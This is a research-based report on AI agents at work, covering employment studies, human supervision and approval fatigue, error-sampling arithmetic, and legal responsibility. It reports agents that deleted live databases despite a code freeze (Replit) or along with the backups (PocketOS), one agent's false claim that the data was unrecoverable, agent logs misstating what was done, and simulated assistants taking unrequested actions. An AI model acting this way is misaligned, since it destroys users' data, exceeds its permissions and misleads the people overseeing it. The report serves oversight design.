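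Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. This may be partly because people use AI for so few hours. Someone who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week and works twice as fast during that time saves less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

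To find out what an agent changed, a study needs to estimate what would have happened without it. Only about 12 of Pan and colleagues' respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Another quarter said no meaningful comparison existed, often because the old process mixed software and manual steps. Of those who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, which may be only ten people. All of them had an agent in production or in a pilot, so the count mostly excludes teams that compared the options and chose the alternative.

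The strongest comparison in this area concerns jobs and covers AI in general. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) links Denmark's official survey of firms' technology to monthly payroll records. It compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that hadn't adopted it, measuring how far each firm's employment departed from its earlier trend. After two years, employment at the adopters had fallen 6% further below trend than at the other firms. By late 2025 the gap was 11%.

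The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying people off. Employment at the adopters was 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below trend in other occupations. This pattern makes AI a plausible cause, but firms chose whether to adopt it, and a small firm that already expected to hire fewer office staff may have adopted it for that reason. The study also doesn't measure whether the adopters saved money. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 mostly started with tools much simpler than today's agents.

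The OECD's employer survey and the Danish result can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 11% of employers that used AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of other employers, and that 39% of those using AI had grown. A firm that planned to hire ten people but hired five would tell the OECD that it had grown, but it would fall below its trend in the Danish data. Among firms that attributed cuts to AI, 38% had paused hiring, 28% had laid people off and 31% had done both.

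The two studies differ more clearly on company size. OECD's *The employment impact of AI* finds a larger risk for workers at large employers, whereas in Denmark the effect came only from smaller ones. The studies cover different countries and years and use different methods, so neither result can settle the question.

### Abandoned projects

The best-known figures on abandoned agent projects are predictions rather than counts of projects that companies abandoned. In 2025 Gartner forecast that over 40% of agentic AI projects would be scrapped. That year it also forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%, as Su and colleagues note.

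Respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey could say that a system had been retired or cancelled, but the main results exclude those systems. Su and colleagues mention failed ideas but don't count them. McKinsey's categories run from no use to scaling, so a company that tried an agent and gave it up might choose "no use", the same answer as a company that never tried one.

A proper count would list projects when companies approve them and follow each one, including those that nobody later wants to discuss. It would also record why each project ended. If the accounts department tests the invoice agent for a month and cancels it because a fixed workflow does the job for less, the company has made a good decision for the price of a month's trial. Without the reasons, that project would count the same as one that ended after two years because nobody ever checked the agent's lists against the real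 invoices.

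## How well people can supervise agents

Most teams that deploy agents rely on a person to catch mistakes. How many that person catches depends on what they can see and how much time they have to review it, and some mistakes can no longer be fixed by the time anyone notices them.

### Four forms of supervision

A person can approve each action in advance, watch the agent live, review the finished work or audit the logs later.

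| Form | What the supervisor must know | What comes too late to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the action will change, whether the task needs it and whether anyone can reverse it | An irreversible action that the supervisor approved by mistake |
| Watching live | The plan, the state of the page and what should happen next | Anything faster than the supervisor's reaction, such as a deletion |
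| Reviewing finished work | What a correct result looks like and which source proves it | Emails, payments and posts that the agent sent along the way |
| Auditing logs | What normal activity looks like and where the original records are | Most irreversible actions, plus every repeat of an error since the last audit |

When the browser agent is about to dispute invoice NF-2217, a prompt containing only "click e21" is nearly useless. The employee needs to know that the click will submit a dispute, that the form contains €2,130.00, and whether Norfield lets customers withdraw a dispute.

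In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers did little real-time monitoring. They set limits before writing their first request, worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a similar mix of approaches among software practitioners, who supervised more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Both studies cover software work, which is easier to test and undo than most office work.

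### What people approve

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approvals with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

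- Every action: 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions.
- Model review: 44 people decided on the 10 actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven unnecessary ones.
- Standing rules: 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
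| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All unnecessary actions carried out | 40% | 46% | 60% |

These rates depend partly on which actions count as unnecessary. Nearly 90% of the people who decided on every action approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would find helpful. Excluding that call, their approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was unrelated to the tasks.

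Standing rules gave weaker protection because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. It is unclear why they approved so many, since they saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back. People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a company can't judge its approval system by asking employees whether they feel in control.

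No real money or accounts were at stake, and people may be more careful with their own. The session also took about 11 minutes, which is too short to measure approval fatigue.

Some evidence on fatigue comes from accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. The reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

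Sending fewer actions to a person for approval can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve without reading as requests accumulate. In its example, a system that sends the reviewer 500 actions a day does worse than one that sends five. The best number for a real office depends on how quickly its employees tire, which the model can't determine.

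According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both consider approval fatigue a core weakness. Some platforms now let people do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, can let a person change an action's details before it runs. An employee who agrees with filing a dispute but sees the wrong amount on the form could then correct it.

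### What people miss in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry listing three items in a food order when the basket contained two. An agent's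 log can be wrong, just as its answer can, so an auditor also needs to check the system the agent changed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, which can be sensible even if the agent carries out one step badly.

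For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers from an agent running GPT-5, half of them wrong. They saw four answers in the original interface and four in the new one. The published averages imply these results:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
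| Correct judgments, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers spotted, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. Its small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people would otherwise have rejected. It also made people more confident when they missed an error. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's log, so even false claims in the log got a tick.

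The time saved could be due to chance because there were so few participants. The tasks were also questions with one right answer, which are easier to judge than a proposal or a slide deck. But the participants were experienced users who knew they were looking for errors, and they still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower detection in programming. In its October study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and for 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

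Knowledge of the work mattered more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them. So a company choosing someone to review the contract agent's output should probably pick a lawyer who knows renewal clauses over one who uses agents all day.

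Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time went into the repair itself, so this doesn't prove that slower reading would catch more defects. Participants also rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded. Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how sure they are.

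Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people and a different mix of tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Even a smaller drop would matter in office work, where dozens of correct records may separate two wrong ones.

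Feedback may help people fix silent defects. Participants fixed 28% of them in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They had also had more practice by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to feedback alone.

Over longer periods, reviewers may lose the knowledge they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand over a task get less practice at it and become worse at spotting problems. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep their skills. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how large it is for agents.

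### How many errors a reviewer leaves

Suppose an agent enters 1,000 supplier records a day and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who reads every record and catches 70% of the errors finds 14 and misses 6. At 30 seconds a record, the review takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, longer than most people's working day.

If the records chosen for review contain a share *a* of the *E* errors, and the reviewer catches a share *s* of those, the number left is

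*E*(1 − *as*).

A random sample of 100 records contains about a tenth of the errors, so checking it leaves about 20 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 18.6 errors. A company can do better if it knows where errors are likely or expensive. Suppose 200 of the records involve new suppliers or changed bank details, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. Each of those 12 errors costs €500 to correct, and each of the other eight costs €10.

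| What the reviewer reads | Time | Errors left | Cost of the errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | €6,080 |
| All 1,000 records | 8 h 20 min | 6 | €1,824 |
| 100 records at random | 50 min | 18.6 | €5,654 |
| The 200 risky records | 1 h 40 min | 11.6 | €1,880 |
| The 200 risky records and 100 of the others at random | 2 h 30 min | 10.9 | €1,873 |

Reading only the 200 risky records takes a fifth of the time of reading all 1,000. It leaves nearly twice as many errors, but they do about the same total damage. This comparison assumes that the reviewer still catches 70% of errors after several hours. If fatigue cut that to 40%, reading all 1,000 records would leave 12 errors, slightly more than a careful review of the 200 risky ones.

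The random sample in the last row saves only €7, but it tests whether the company is still right about which records are risky. On a normal day, the reviewer would usually find one error or none in those 100 ordinary records. If a supplier changed its invoice layout and the error rate in ordinary records rose to 10%, the reviewer would find about seven.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends this kind of statistical quality control, including sequential sampling, which decides after each sample whether to continue. It also describes giving each result to a fresh agent for review. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the second agent may have the same blind spots as the first, so a person should also check a sample of the results it passes.

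The 70% in this example is an assumption, and a company should measure its own figure. It could plant 50 known errors among the records over a few weeks and count how many the reviewer finds. It would then have to remove any the reviewer missed before anybody used the records.

Checking can also stop being worthwhile. In a mathematical model, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that a reviewer needs an average of *κ* minutes to find an existing error and *R* minutes to repair it, while an error that escapes costs *c* minutes later. Checking then pays only if the error rate is above

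*κ* / (*c* − *R*).

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and dealing with a missed one takes 10 hours, the threshold error rate is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below this, a company would need 352 checked results with no errors, assuming the checker misses nothing. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the company would need about 500 results that appear clean. The count would have to start again after a new model or a changed form, since either could alter the error rate.

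### The Replit database deletion

Even a good reviewer can do little once an agent has destroyed the data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the AI agent from the programming platform Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

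The agent then told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but he recovered it manually. The agent also attributed the deletion to panic, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

The freeze failed because it was only text in the agent's context window, and no software enforced it. An enforced approval step might have helped if the approval request had identified the live database and Lemkin had read it. The most reliable control would have been a separate live database that the agent had no permission to change, but SaaStr hadn't realised that the test version and the live app shared one database.

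Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the company would separate the two databases automatically, improve its restore function and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Replit's *Development and production databases* now states that the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't modify the original.

Users now make fewer decisions, but they need to understand each one. When a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same changes to the live database's structure that the agent made to the test database's. It flags any changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it's a rename, the data in that column is lost.

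Other companies have repeated the mistake. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, which is all the time anyone watching live would have had to react. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one command also removed the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, founder Jeremy Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access token worked far beyond the test environment.

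In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described another agent with access to a production server. These cases show what can happen, but not how often, because news outlets don't report on agents that delete nothing.

### Access limits compared with attention

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a person in the workflow can still fail to supervise an agent if they see too little, step in too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. On the author's own website, the agent can only propose changes in a fixed format. It can't publish a page or write to the live database, and this restriction holds even when the person supervising it is tired.

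But access limits don't stop permitted actions that are wrong. If the browser agent may submit disputes, it could submit one with the wrong total. Broad bans can also block useful work. In Yan's experiment, a ban on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. A single "allow" or "never" rule for all spending, sending or deleting couldn't have separated necessary actions from unnecessary ones, although a ban on reading private information would have blocked only unnecessary actions.

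People can also recognise problems that nobody anticipated. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study often changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results. Someone who never looks at the work before it goes out can't do that.

The strength of a limit depends on what enforces it. Yan also built software in which a model sorts tools into categories, so that a user's rule could cover all of them. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. A database can enforce a limit without relying on a model's classification, by denying the agent's account permission to delete.

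When damage could be severe and irreversible, the case for limiting an agent's access is stronger than the case for relying on human review. Reviewers in these experiments let through about 40% to 60% of the problems, whereas a separate database would have protected SaaStr's data even if nobody had noticed a problem. However, no experiment has compared the two methods on the same errors, and people may catch more problems when their own company's money is at stake.

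This suggests giving the invoice agent read access to the invoices and letting it save drafts without approval. An employee would then approve only the dispute or the email to Norfield, after seeing the invoice and the proposed total side by side. Asking for approval of all 83 tool calls would use up the employee's attention on steps that change nothing.

### Who answers for an agent's action

An agent isn't a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on a company or an individual, and it can be difficult to identify which one. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved the company that used the agent, the maker of Cursor, the developer of the model and the hosting provider. Darous notes that delegating tasks to agents makes each party's responsibilities harder to identify, but that the main European laws on data protection and AI already apply.

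The deploying company usually has the broadest responsibility. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it stays responsible when it delegates the work to software. If a file agent shows a salary review to the wrong employees, the employer can't excuse itself by saying that nobody approved that step.

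A vendor that handles personal data only on the company's instructions is normally a processor, with its own legal duties, including keeping the data secure. Outside data protection, who pays for an error depends largely on the contract. The Replit case shows why responsibility for payment can be disputed, since Masad called the deletion unacceptable, while SaaStr acknowledged that it had wrongly assumed the databases were separate.

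When an action by an agent causes a loss, the employer deals with the customer or supplier who suffered it, and the employee who approved the action generally answers to the employer. An employee who approves carelessly may face consequences at work, but the employer would have a weak case for blaming someone whose approval request showed only "click e21", or who received 500 requests that day.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its detailed rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. An agent that only matches invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

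The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, so companies should check the current text for the start date.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment and to keep people meaningfully accountable. Ignoring the framework doesn't in itself break the law, but an agent's actions remain subject to ordinary data and contract law. The British data protection authority's report on agentic AI and Darous's article for its French counterpart create no new legal duties either, but they can help a company understand how regulators approach existing law. Darous expects that companies will need to adapt how they apply these rules to agents,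 partly because agents keep memories and pass personal data between many services.
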